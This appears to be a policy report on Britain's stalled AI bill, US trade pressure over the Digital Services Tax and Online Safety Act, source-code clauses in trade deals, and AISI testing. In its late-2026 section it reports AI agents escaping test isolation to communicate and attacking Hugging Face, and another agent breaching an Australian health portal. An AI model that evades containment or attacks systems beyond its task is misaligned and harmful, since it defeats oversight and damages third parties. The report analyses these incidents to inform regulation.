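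Internal documents could decide between these explanations. If no complete draft of the bill existed at the end of 2024, the first delay can be explained without reference to the United States. If there was a complete draft, the advice Kyle received between November 2024 and February 2025 should show what stopped it. A recommendation to delay from before the US election would be strong evidence against fear of Trump as the cause.

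It would also help to know whether trade negotiators or the British embassy in Washington commented on the draft. If they warned that it could damage the tariff talks, that would be direct evidence that the government anticipated an American reaction. If they never saw it, any fear of retaliation was probably a guess by politicians. Records of meetings with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI could show whether the government had similar concerns about investment, if officials noted what the companies said about the bill.

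The most useful document for the period after the signing would be the department's request for time in the 2026 session. Departments compete for places in the King's Speech, and a committee of ministers decides which bills to include. If Kendall asked for the AI bill and her colleagues turned it down, their reasons matter more than hers. If she never asked, it matters whether she had decided against it before 18 September.

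## What did Washington demand when it paused the deal?

In December 2025 the United States paused the Technology Prosperity Deal and pressed Britain over its Digital Services Tax, its Online Safety Act, and its rules on food and industrial goods. The published accounts of those demands do not mention frontier AI rules. A year later Britain still had the tax and the Act, and the two governments had revived only part of the deal.

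### The pause

The New York Times was the first to report the pause, in mid-December. *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (Smout, 2025) cites the newspaper's report that Britain's online safety rules, digital tax and food safety restrictions had frustrated US officials. British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December. TRT World reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X the same day that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work could resume. He was invoking the condition that tied the memorandum to the Economic Prosperity Deal, and he did not say how much progress would be enough.

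A British government spokesperson looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible". But ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax, Smout reported. In City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, an official briefed on the talks called the pause "hardball negotiating" and said, "We'll stand our ground."

Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, and Liz Kendall, his successor as technology secretary, had been in Washington the week before. Each had been the minister responsible for the AI bill. City AM reported that their talks covered steel, whisky tariffs and critical minerals. Kyle's office said he had met the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and that both sides would continue negotiating in January.

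Kratsios described the problem as slow progress on commitments Britain had already made, but some of the demands went beyond those commitments. The May terms left digital trade for later negotiation and did not settle the Digital Services Tax. TechInformed pointed out that the terms also affirm that food imports must meet the importing country's standards. Britain had agreed to let in more American beef on that basis, so it could fairly argue that it was meeting the terms.

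The timing suggests the tax was the immediate irritant. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had confirmed in her Budget only weeks earlier that she would keep it. The Financial Times, as relayed by TRT World, emphasized food and industrial goods more, though nothing so recent had happened there. American negotiators probably had a long list of demands and used the pause to press them all.

### The tax and the Act

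Parliament passed the Digital Services Tax in 2020 as a stopgap until countries agreed to reform the international tax system, which they never did (Chatham House, *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations*, 2025). A search engine can earn a lot from British users and book the profit in another country, so Britain taxes the revenue instead, at 2%. According to Kirkwood, a company pays only if its revenues exceed £500 million worldwide and £25 million from users in Britain.

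The tax raised £944 million in the last financial year, according to The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026). At a rate of 2%, that implies about £47 billion of taxable revenue. The £944 million is less than 0.1% of what the British government collects each year, but a chancellor short of money would still have to replace it.

Washington objects that the tax singles out American companies. The Spectator agreed, and claimed that every company above the thresholds is American. TaxWatch, a British research group, argued that American groups may pay a large share because they earn more, and that a flat rate does not discriminate against the companies with the most revenue. Both sides have a point, since the rate is neutral but Parliament knew roughly which companies the thresholds would catch.

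The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. It applies to both British and foreign sites, but the largest platforms are American. The regulator, Ofcom, has been able to enforce the duties on illegal content since March 2025 and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. American officials worry that the Act stifles free speech, according to Scottish Financial News' *PM confirms digital services tax on table in US tariff talks*.

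The companies these two laws cover overlap only partly with the developers the AI bill would bind. Google and Meta run large platforms and also train frontier models. Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, so it has much less reason to care about a tax on search engines and marketplaces.

| British rule | Reported American complaint | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Tax | It singles out American companies | In force; Britain is willing to discuss it |
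| Online Safety Act | It restricts speech and burdens American platforms | In force; talks stalled when last reported |
| Food standards | They keep out some American farm products | Britain has agreed a beef quota but not American standards |
| Rules on industrial goods | They hinder American exports | No concession reported |
| Frontier AI rules | None reported | Britain has no such law |

### Was frontier AI on the list?

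The newspapers that reported the pause had different sources and stressed different complaints, but none listed AI rules among the demands. CCIA (2025), an American lobby group for technology companies, did not bring them up either. Its statement on the pause criticised taxes on US multinationals and "regulators wielding unprecedented powers", a description that fits Ofcom well enough but not AISI, which has no legal powers.

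Donald Trump's own complaints also left out AI safety. In August 2025, a month before he signed the deal, he attacked "Digital Taxes, Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations", according to *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax* (Coates, 2026).

The lists in the newspapers do not mention AI, which is fairly good evidence that Washington did not make frontier AI rules a condition of resuming the deal in December 2025. The unnamed officials who supplied the lists were willing to complain about food rules and had no obvious reason to keep quiet about AI. However, they may have mentioned only what annoyed them most, and Washington could have asked British ministers privately to drop the AI bill.

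It is weaker evidence about how Washington would have reacted to an actual bill. Kirkwood describes a February 2025 White House memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American firms. Labour had promised to regulate a "handful" of companies, nearly all of them American. The argument against the Digital Services Tax would have applied to the AI bill with very few changes, and British officials could have seen that without Washington pointing it out.

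Kendall's review of gaps in the Online Safety Act could lead ministers to extend it to more chatbots. American objections to the Act would then also apply to British rules for AI products, though not to the testing of frontier models.

### From nuclear talks to tariff threats

The two governments hesitantly resumed work in February 2026. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Varun Chandra, Starmer's envoy on trade and investment, had met Greer at Davos in January and agreed with him to begin with nuclear technology. Officials started discussing a joint summit on fusion, and the British side had constructive talks with Kratsios about technology. But Britain still had not promised to accept American food standards, and the disputes over the tax and online safety were unresolved.

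Nuclear power was an easy place to start because companies in both countries already had projects and neither government had to give up a law to help them. The British energy company Centrica and the American firm X-energy, for example, had a plan to build reactors at Hartlepool. Washington was apparently willing to cooperate where it saw a benefit, even though Britain had not changed the rules that American officials had complained about in December.

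In April Trump threatened a "big tariff" if Britain kept its digital services tax. Britain had far more to lose from tariffs than from a pause in cooperation. The Treasury answered that the tax was "fair" and proportionate, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).

At the end of June he raised the threat to 100%, but accounts differ on which countries it covered. *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) described it as covering any country with a digital services tax, which would include Britain. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* described a narrower threat against EU countries that were planning new ones. In August, weeks after Andy Burnham became prime minister, Greer made clear that Britain was a target. He accused Britain of using American companies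 as "piggy banks", and The Spectator reported that he had renewed threats to tear up the trade deal and put 100% tariffs on British exports, insisting that this was "not a bluff".

Burnham's government softened its position somewhat. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) called the government's response a concession. Politico's account, which Kirkwood cites, makes the concession look smaller, because Britain was open to discussing the tax but wanted to replace it with "a global solution" once there was one. Britain had introduced the tax in 2020 on much the same understanding, so the government had mostly restated its old position in a friendlier tone. But ministers had said in December 2025 that they would not negotiate the tax away, and eight months later they were offering to talk about it.

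Britain had wavered before. In the spring of 2025, Starmer told MPs that both the tax and the Online Safety Act were under discussion with Washington. City AM reported that officials had looked for ways to soften the tax for American companies without collecting less overall, and Kirkwood writes that Britain almost cut it. When Canada abandoned its own digital tax at the end of June to restart trade talks, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg Government that changes to the British tax had not been under consideration for some time (*UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure*, 2025).

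#### What a tariff could cost

The Spectator said there was a high chance that Britain would have to give in, because the tax raises so little compared with the £200 billion of exports Britain sends to the United States. That comparison overstates the risk, because most of those exports are services, which tariffs don't touch. Goods exports are roughly £60 billion.

A rough calculation still favours giving in. If a 100% tariff halved the goods exports and the whole £30 billion counted as a loss, keeping the £944 million from the tax would be worthwhile only if the chance of the tariff were below about 3%. The real loss would be smaller, because exporters could sell some of the goods elsewhere and would save the cost of making the rest. If it were £10 billion, the threshold would be about 9%.

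Ministers kept the tax anyway. They may have doubted, with some reason, that Trump would act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and his administration began to rebuild them under Section 301, a trade law that has officials investigate the other country's conduct before imposing tariffs. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* reports that one set of these investigations took from March to November. Britain was not among the 16 economies involved. But Trump could still move quickly under other powers, and in the summer of 2026 he put 100% tariffs on drones and generic medicines.

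Ministers may also have wanted to keep the tax for reasons besides revenue. Chatham House had warned that giving it up would probably be unpopular and could undermine wider attempts to regulate large technology companies. If Britain dropped the tax under threat, American negotiators would have good reason to use the same threat against other laws.

### The autumn of 2026

On 22 September, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. A British defence taskforce and the US Department of War's AI office would work together on systems to protect critical infrastructure and deter attacks, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The two countries could evidently cooperate on military AI while the larger deal was half suspended, which makes the suspension look less harmful to Britain.

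Burnham and Trump did not agree on AI rules. Burnham called for common global standards on the same trip, and within an hour Trump told the UN General Assembly that he condemned "globalist" attempts to regulate superintelligence. The two men then met for almost an hour. Downing Street repeatedly declined to confirm that Burnham had raised AI, according to the Romanian site Calea Europeană's *Donald Trump l-a lăudat pe premierul britanic în prima întâlnire*, though he did raise American tariffs and their effect on a factory in north-east England. If Burnham did not raise AI, he may have feared retaliation, or he may have thought the factory was a better use of the meeting.

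By then, Trump plainly opposed international AI regulation. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had rejected Burnham's plan to pursue global rules through the G20, which Britain was about to chair. But opposing global rules is different from making a British statute a trade issue, and the reports do not connect the two.

Britain moved further from what Washington wanted on food. Greer complained in September that choosing Brussels over the United States was "a problem" for the trade deal, according to The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026). Britain and the EU still concluded a food agreement in November. In return for fewer border checks, Britain would follow EU food rules as they change, probably from early 2028, according to Calea Europeană's *Andy Burnham a discutat cu Ursula von der Leyen despre o resetare*. That would make it very hard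 for Britain to accept American food standards as well. techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* reported that Britain and the EU also planned a digital partnership that could cover AI safety and online safety.

The Digital Services Tax appears to have survived the autumn too. Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the main revenue measures of John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, and includes no change to the tax. In late October, Kirkwood still described the technology deal as only partly revived and its future as uncertain. Neither government appears to have announced a settlement by December.

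### Keeping a law and proposing one

Britain kept both laws and let Washington suspend a deal that Starmer had called a "generational step change". Even after the threats of 100% tariffs, it had offered only talks. A government this stubborn over a tax worth less than £1 billion a year could presumably have defended a duty on nine developers to keep commitments they had already made.

The suspension itself did little harm, however, since no company is known to have withdrawn a pledge because of it. The tariff threats were more serious, and ministers softened their language after those.

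The tax and the Act also had protection that the AI bill lacked. To abolish the tax, Healey would have to ask Parliament to repeal it and then find nearly £1 billion elsewhere, and people would notice. In a September 2026 letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaign groups asked him and Burnham to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Polling from August 2025, reported by investingLive (2026), found that two-thirds of Britons and nearly 80% of Labour voters wanted the government to enforce its digital tax laws even if that strained relations with Trump.

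Britain's resistance over the Digital Services Tax is weak evidence of whether fear of Washington held back the AI bill, because a minister could defend the tax in public and quietly shelve the bill to avoid adding to the quarrel. Ministers could drop the bill simply by leaving it out of the next King's Speech, with no revenue to replace and no regulator's powers to remove. More than 100 parliamentarians wanted binding rules, but they could not point to a day on which the government had abandoned them.

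Britain can still pass a new law despite US objections if enough people want it. Washington's complaints about the Online Safety Act did not stop ministers from banning social media for under-16s, a measure that burdened the same American platforms.

The pause may have changed how ministers judged the risk of an AI law. It showed them that Washington would act on its complaints, which gave them reason to raise their estimate of q, the chance of retaliation. It also showed that they could live with a suspended deal, which lowered T, the harm. Neither lesson can explain why no bill appeared in 2025, because ministers had already stopped giving a date for it in November, a month before the pause.

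## Could a trade agreement limit British AI rules in law?

Unlike the Technology Prosperity Deal, a binding trade agreement might limit the AI laws Britain can pass. In May 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to negotiate provisions on digital trade, but they do not appear to have published any by December 2026. American agreements with other countries suggest what the United States might ask for. The most important clause for AI would stop Britain from making American companies hand over source code. Its exceptions would determine whether it also stopped safety testing.

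Even a strict clause could not invalidate an Act of Parliament, because British courts apply an Act even if it conflicts with a treaty. But the United States could start a formal dispute, and if it won, it could usually withdraw some of its own concessions, for example by raising tariffs. Companies normally cannot invoke these clauses themselves, as Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*.

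Trump has threatened Britain with tariffs without any such ruling. A treaty would still add pressure, because it would remain in force after he left office and government lawyers could cite it against a draft bill. According to Jones and colleagues, the EU had to narrow its AI Act during drafting to keep it consistent with source-code clauses in its trade agreements. That is a clearer case of regulatory chill than anything that happened to Britain's AI bill, although the EU still passed a far stricter law than Labour had planned.

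### Source code, discrimination and data

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write for a computer. Some governments demanded it from foreign companies as a condition of doing business, and trade negotiators responded by banning such demands. Under the ban, a government usually may not require "transfer of, or access to, source code" before it lets a foreign company sell or use its software.

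The agreements do not define source code, and computer scientists told Jones and colleagues that computer science has no settled definition either. A broad reading could include algorithms, training data and perhaps application programming interfaces (APIs), which outside users use to send requests to a model. Britain's agreement with Ukraine covers algorithms embedded in the code but not prose descriptions of them, so a regulator could still demand a written explanation of how a model works.

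Many of these agreements also protect proprietary information about encryption. That could matter if a developer encrypted parts of its system to avoid scrutiny.

Non-discrimination rules forbid a government from treating foreign companies worse than its own. They pose a different problem for the AI bill because it would bind mostly American companies. Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, notes that recent American deals do not define discrimination, and that duties with a size threshold might count as discriminatory. Britain could reasonably answer that a threshold based on what a model can do would apply to a British company as soon as it built such a model. American negotiators could reply that, until then, every smaller British developer would be exempt, which is similar to their complaint about the Digital Services Tax.

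Limits on data localisation stop a government from requiring companies to keep data inside the country. A testing duty could avoid this problem, since AISI needs access to a model but not necessarily a copy in Britain. The limits might matter if ministers wanted developers to store models or records of AI incidents at a secure British site.

### One testing duty, three clauses

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, proposed a British regulator that could compel access to models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Suppose Parliament passes a law along these lines and gives the job to AISI. An American developer must submit each new frontier model 30 days before releasing it in Britain. AISI can test the model through an API and demand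 its training code and weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The developer allows the API tests but withholds the code. AISI blocks the release, and Washington complains under a new trade agreement.

If the agreement has no exception for regulators, the United States would probably win a dispute over the training code, because the developer is American, the training code is source code on any definition, and the law makes access to it a condition of sale. Britain could probably keep the API tests, because AISI sees only the model's answers, unless the API itself counts as source code. The weights are harder to classify because programmers do not write them, yet people often use "code" for machine-learning models too.

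Britain could defend its AI rules under the general exceptions in most trade agreements, which cover measures to protect public order or human health. Jones and colleagues cite legal scholars who think regulators should rely on these exceptions only in exceptional, high-risk cases. AISI could more easily show that level of risk for a model that helps people build chemical weapons than for every model above a threshold. Trade agreements usually also have a security exception, and AISI's focus on security might help Britain use it.

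If the agreement has an exception for regulators, its effect will depend on its wording. Under Cambodia's 2025 agreement with the United States, which Giardini reproduces, a regulator can demand source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Britain would argue that testing one named model is a specific examination. The United States could answer that a duty covering every new model is not specific. Critics raised the same problem with older American agreements, which let regulators ask for code only case by case and so prevented them from routinely checking products before release.

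Britain's agreement with Ukraine drops the word "specific" and extends the exception to "designated" bodies that check products against standards. AISI's demand would very likely be lawful under that wording if Parliament had made AISI a regulator, but AISI might not qualify in its present form.

| Duty on the developer | No exception for regulators | Exception for "specific" examinations | Wider exception, as with Ukraine |
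|---|---|---|---|
| Let AISI question the model through an API | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Give AISI the weights | Unclear | Arguable | Very likely lawful |
| Give AISI the training code | Breach, unless a general exception applies | Arguable | Very likely lawful |
| Give a private auditor the training code | Breach, unless a general exception applies | Probably a breach | Unclear, because nobody has defined the "designated" bodies |

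The narrow bill that Kyle described in 2024 would probably have fallen mostly in the first row. A source-code clause would limit a later, stronger law more. Jones and colleagues argue that Britain will need such a law, because auditors who can only question a model from outside miss a lot, and a poor audit can make people trust a model when they shouldn't.

### What Washington has obtained elsewhere

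The May 2025 promise to negotiate on digital trade covers services, including financial services. A separate promise covers paperless trade and customs procedures. Neither mentions source code or algorithms. Chorlins, of the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that there was no specific language on the key topics.

Other countries have promised the United States more. By December 2025, when Giardini published his survey, Cambodia and Malaysia had both made source-code commitments. Malaysia's had more exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and government procurement, and a footnote elsewhere in its digital chapter affirmed Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. Both countries also promised to consult the United States before signing any other digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Such a promise would be awkward for Britain, which plans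 a digital partnership with the EU.

Argentina, Guatemala and South Korea joined Cambodia and Malaysia in promising not to discriminate against American digital companies or products, and several countries accepted free flows of data. The EU and Switzerland promised less. Switzerland mostly stated intentions, and qualified the one on data by referring to legitimate public policy objectives. The EU ruled out network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate, but its joint statement with the US does not mention source code. Britain's bargaining position is closer to Switzerland's than to Cambodia's, so it could probably avoid the strictest wording.

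Giardini found AI policy mainly in investment plans and in the technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. He expected AI rules to come up in later negotiations.

American pressure on digital rules continued in 2026. St. Louis (2026), of the campaign group Public Citizen, wrote that the US trade representative's annual list of foreign trade barriers had expanded its targeting of digital safety rules. In August, Greer announced that a deal with Canada would include "digital trade alignment", without publishing its text. Geist, in *Digital Trade Alignment*, expected it to cover data flows and to turn concessions that Canada had already made, such as dropping its digital tax, into commitments that a later government would struggle to reverse. He also observed that the United States had tended to object to laws in force rather than pending bills. That may help explain why American officials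 did not complain about Britain's AI bill, but a source-code clause would apply to future laws too.

Geist suggested that Canada ask in return for a guarantee that its companies and agencies would face the same security requirements as American ones, because the US government now controls who can use the most capable AI models. Britain could ask for the same. After the interruption to AISI's work in September 2026, a treaty right to test American models might help AISI more than a perfect exception for source code.

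### What Britain has already signed

British governments have accepted source-code clauses without American pressure. They agreed to such clauses in deals with the EU, Australia, Singapore and Ukraine, and by joining the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries. The 2020 agreement with Japan also protects algorithms expressed in source code. In July 2026 Britain agreed another source-code clause with Switzerland, according to techUK's *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update*, though the two governments had yet to sign the agreement or publish its text.

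| British agreement | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|
| CPTPP | Make a company change its source code to comply with the law; the exception does not cover access |
| EU | Demand code for some purposes, including competition law |
| Singapore | Demand code, including to monitor compliance with codes of conduct and standards |
| Ukraine | Demand code for investigations, inspections and examinations |
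| New Zealand | Not limited, because New Zealand no longer accepts these clauses |

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP trade pact did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms. New Zealand then stopped negotiating source-code clauses.

Source-code clauses protect companies based in the countries that signed them. The United States has no such agreement with Britain, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot normally benefit from one, but the French developer Mistral can. A British law would presumably treat all developers alike, so its drafters already have to consider these treaties. Because Britain has signed such clauses, its negotiators could hardly tell Washington that they object to them in principle, but they could insist on the exceptions they obtained from Ukraine.

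### The campaigners and the industry

The Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition that campaigns on trade policy, published *The Price of the Deal* in October 2026. AFTINET, a fellow campaign network, summarised it in *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*. The coalition compared American trade agreements with six areas of British policy, including AI safety, online safety and competition. It warned that source-code clauses would make it significantly harder for regulators to require safety tests or independent audits, or to find out how AI systems work. It also thought that broad non-discrimination and secrecy rules could hamper Ofcom's access to platforms' algorithms and let the United States challenge the Digital Services Tax even without an explicit ban on it.

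This is a reasonable use of precedent, but it shows only what Washington has asked of other countries, not of Britain. The coalition's claim about independent audits is well supported, because the exceptions are weakest there. Its claim about safety testing is too broad, because AISI can test a finished model without seeing source code, and a well-drafted exception would let it see the code as well. The coalition campaigns against such agreements, so it has little reason to dwell on the exceptions.

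Others had made the same argument before Trump returned to office. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* warned that the digital trade rules industry wanted would thwart pre-deployment testing. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source-code clauses, saying that they restricted the room to regulate AI and other technologies. The American government has since changed its mind, as its agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia show.

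Technology companies want a British agreement of this kind. The trade bodies techUK (2025) and ITI called for strong digital provisions the day after the two countries announced the May terms. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Delivering on the prosperity deal for digital* made the American industry's case for a "robust agreement". Their best argument is that source code is a trade secret. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has good reason to fear that a foreign official will leak it or pass it to a competitor. The exceptions let regulators see code as long as they prevent unauthorised disclosure. The British government does not appear to have answered the coalition's report, but it could point to the text it agreed with Ukraine.

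Jones and colleagues accept that the Ukraine text was significant progress, but they doubt that Britain needs source-code clauses. The governments that force companies to disclose code have not signed treaties containing these clauses, and companies can already enforce trade-secret law. They would prefer Britain to drop the clauses. If it keeps them, they want a narrow definition of source code that excludes APIs, and an exception for anyone carrying out checks for a regulator. Those two changes would make most of the doubtful entries in the testing example lawful.

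### A text nobody has published

The coalition says a digital trade agreement is under negotiation, and Kirkwood asks whether the government will trade away regulatory powers for closer ties with Washington. Neither quotes a draft. It is not publicly known whether American negotiators have proposed a source-code clause, what exceptions they would accept, or whether either side has raised frontier AI.

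Talks on rules of any kind seem to have moved slowly. BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review* found little tangible progress on non-tariff barriers, although the two governments had agreed a text on medicine prices. When a parliamentary inquiry asked which provisions Britain should seek, CCIA's *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026) listed easier customs procedures for low-value parcels first. An agreement limited to customs procedures would not affect the AI bill.

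No digital chapter with the United States was in force between 2024 and 2026, so such a chapter cannot have prevented the law. The risk comes from agreements Britain has yet to sign. Ministers negotiate treaties, and Parliament can delay ratification but cannot amend the text. In the past, only industry had a regular channel for advising on digital trade clauses, through a group the government has since disbanded. Jones and colleagues wanted a new group that would include AISI, whose staff might notice problems that trade officials would miss.

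British negotiators would know which powers to protect if Parliament passed the AI bill before they signed a digital chapter. Otherwise, they will have to guess how much access AISI will need. In 2024, Jones and colleagues thought it was not yet possible to determine how much disclosure good testing of advanced models would require.

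## Why did Britain move towards AI rules in late 2026?

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Washington had revived only part of the Technology Prosperity Deal and OpenAI had put its British data-centre project on hold. If fear of losing the deal and the pledges had held back the AI bill, ministers now had less to lose by introducing it. They moved towards rules that autumn, mostly after AI agents had broken into real organisations. By the end of November they had added a clause on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and proposed an agreement among the G20 countries, but they had not introduced an AI bill.

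### A prime minister who needed persuading

Burnham took office without a plan to regulate AI. When he abolished the science and technology department, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and the cyber bill to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. This split the work between two departments, neither of which had been responsible for the AI bill. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham later told MPs he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet", but was by then "extremely relieved" that he had.

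Kanishka Narayan, the minister, was not pushing for an AI act either, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". That is a fair objection when nobody has decided what a bill should contain, but Labour had had more than two years since its promise to decide.

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents. By 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Such powers would go well beyond Kyle's bill.

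Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. The Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records, but the head of a security company told Infosecurity Magazine that the breach had taken months to detect and disclose. Narayan cited this case in his speech of 12 October. He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that someone would breach Britain's defences too, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

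He also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, though he had no power to stop them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

### Testing with Washington's permission

Narayan had better news about AISI, which was again examining frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the American block on foreign testers. In the government's press release, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials wrote that the evaluations followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". AISI apparently needed American agreement as well as the developer's consent before it could examine Google's latest model, even though Google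 DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The block showed that voluntary testing can stop even when developers are willing to continue, which is an argument for using the AI bill to put the arrangement into law. But it also showed a limit on what a British statute could do. If Parliament had required Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September without AISI testing, while the US government forbade the submission, Anthropic would have had to break an American order or keep the model out of Britain. It would almost certainly have kept the model out, so British companies and public services would have lost access to it and AISI would still have been unable to test it.

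A minister who foresaw this had a new reason for caution. In the minister's calculation, T, the harm from American retaliation, had so far consisted of tariffs and suspended cooperation. After September it also included losing access to the models themselves, which Britain needs for its own defence. Government teams had used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which officials then fixed.

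Associated Press (2026) reported that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. American officials who want to know what these models can do may therefore also have reason to let AISI continue, although nobody has publicly explained why the block ended.

### Who asked for a law

OpenAI had complained about British regulation when it paused Stargate UK in April, but it now called for British legislation on AI. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with principles for AI laws in general. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the principles include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development. Several go further than anything Kyle had proposed.

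If developers wanted rules, ministers had less reason to fear that rules would drive them away, so p in the calculation should have fallen. It would not necessarily have fallen to zero, because a company can support regulation in an essay and still fight the particular bill that a government publishes. Developers may also prefer one set of American rules to separate duties in each country. The firms with the largest British pledges were not the ones that spoke up for legislation. Microsoft and Google, which had promised £27 billion between them, signed an open letter with OpenAI, Anthropic and about a hundred other companies, but they used it to warn about AI-run cyber attacks and call for better security. A policy director at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, welcomed Narayan's plans while warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

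Parliament was less divided. In September its Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward his own bill, though backbench bills seldom become law without the government's help. On 19 November Ben Lake, of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, led a Commons debate and argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. He mainly wanted Britain to seek international rules.

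Peers in the House of Lords tried to use the cyber bill to pass part of the missing law. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", according to a UK Parliament list. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to give AISI statutory powers, which Mondaq connects with the Hugging Face attack. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought a bill covering 12 sectors of national infrastructure left out too much of the economy. The government rejected this. It evidently did not adopt the AISI proposals either, since on 30 November Downing Street was still offering AISI's evaluations to companies as a service.

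### What the AI clause does

The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Two commentators then described the amendment very differently.

Five days later, Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece for the website UnHerd, that ministers were taking powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. After MPs debated the clause in late November, Miller complained in *Cyber security*, an article for the broadcaster LBC, that the clause was "barely scratching the surface". Miller works at HelmGuard, a company that monitors its own AI agents.

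| | Smith, October | Miller, November |
|---|---|---|
| What can the government do? | Inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them test their models | Gather information |
| When? | At its discretion | After an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent |
| To whom? | Developers in any country whose models an essential service uses, as "critical suppliers" | Not specified |
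| With what penalty? | Sanctions, with no amount given | None mentioned |

Both writers were arguing for a position. Smith feared that friction with regulators would delay British access to new models, and Miller wanted a tougher bill. But Miller's account fits better with how the government has described the clause. If ministers thought they were getting a power to inspect AI developers, Downing Street had good reason to mention it when promoting the bill on 30 November. Instead, it listed stricter rules for essential services, the inclusion of data centres and IT providers, a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and tougher fines.

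Smith may still be right about what the clause could become. Ministers plan to settle the details in regulations, and broad enabling words in an act can support regulations that go further than its drafters first intended. The minister did little to clarify the clause's scope. When Chi Onwurah asked him in the Commons for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

But the route through critical suppliers looks narrower than Smith suggests. Under the bill as introduced in November 2025, a regulator could designate a company only if it directly supplied an essential service or another regulated firm, and if a failure of its systems could cause disruption serious enough to affect the economy or daily life. OpenAI might meet that test if an energy company ran its network with an OpenAI agent. A developer would be harder to designate if its open-weight model (one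 that anybody can download and run) reached the energy company through a third party, because the developer would have supplied nothing directly. The government later tabled 64 amendments, some of which gave ministers wider powers over technology suppliers, so the final test could be broader.

The clause's only clear requirement is therefore to provide information after something has gone wrong. Operators of essential services are the obvious people to provide it. Developers would have to do so if a regulator designated them or if ministers named them in the regulations. The original bill set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of its duties. Neither Smith nor Miller connects that figure with the AI clause, and whether it applies to a developer that withholds information may depend on the regulations.

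On this reading the bill would miss most of the incidents that made ministers want it.

| Incident | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes control and disrupts a British power company | The company must report it, and the government can gather information |
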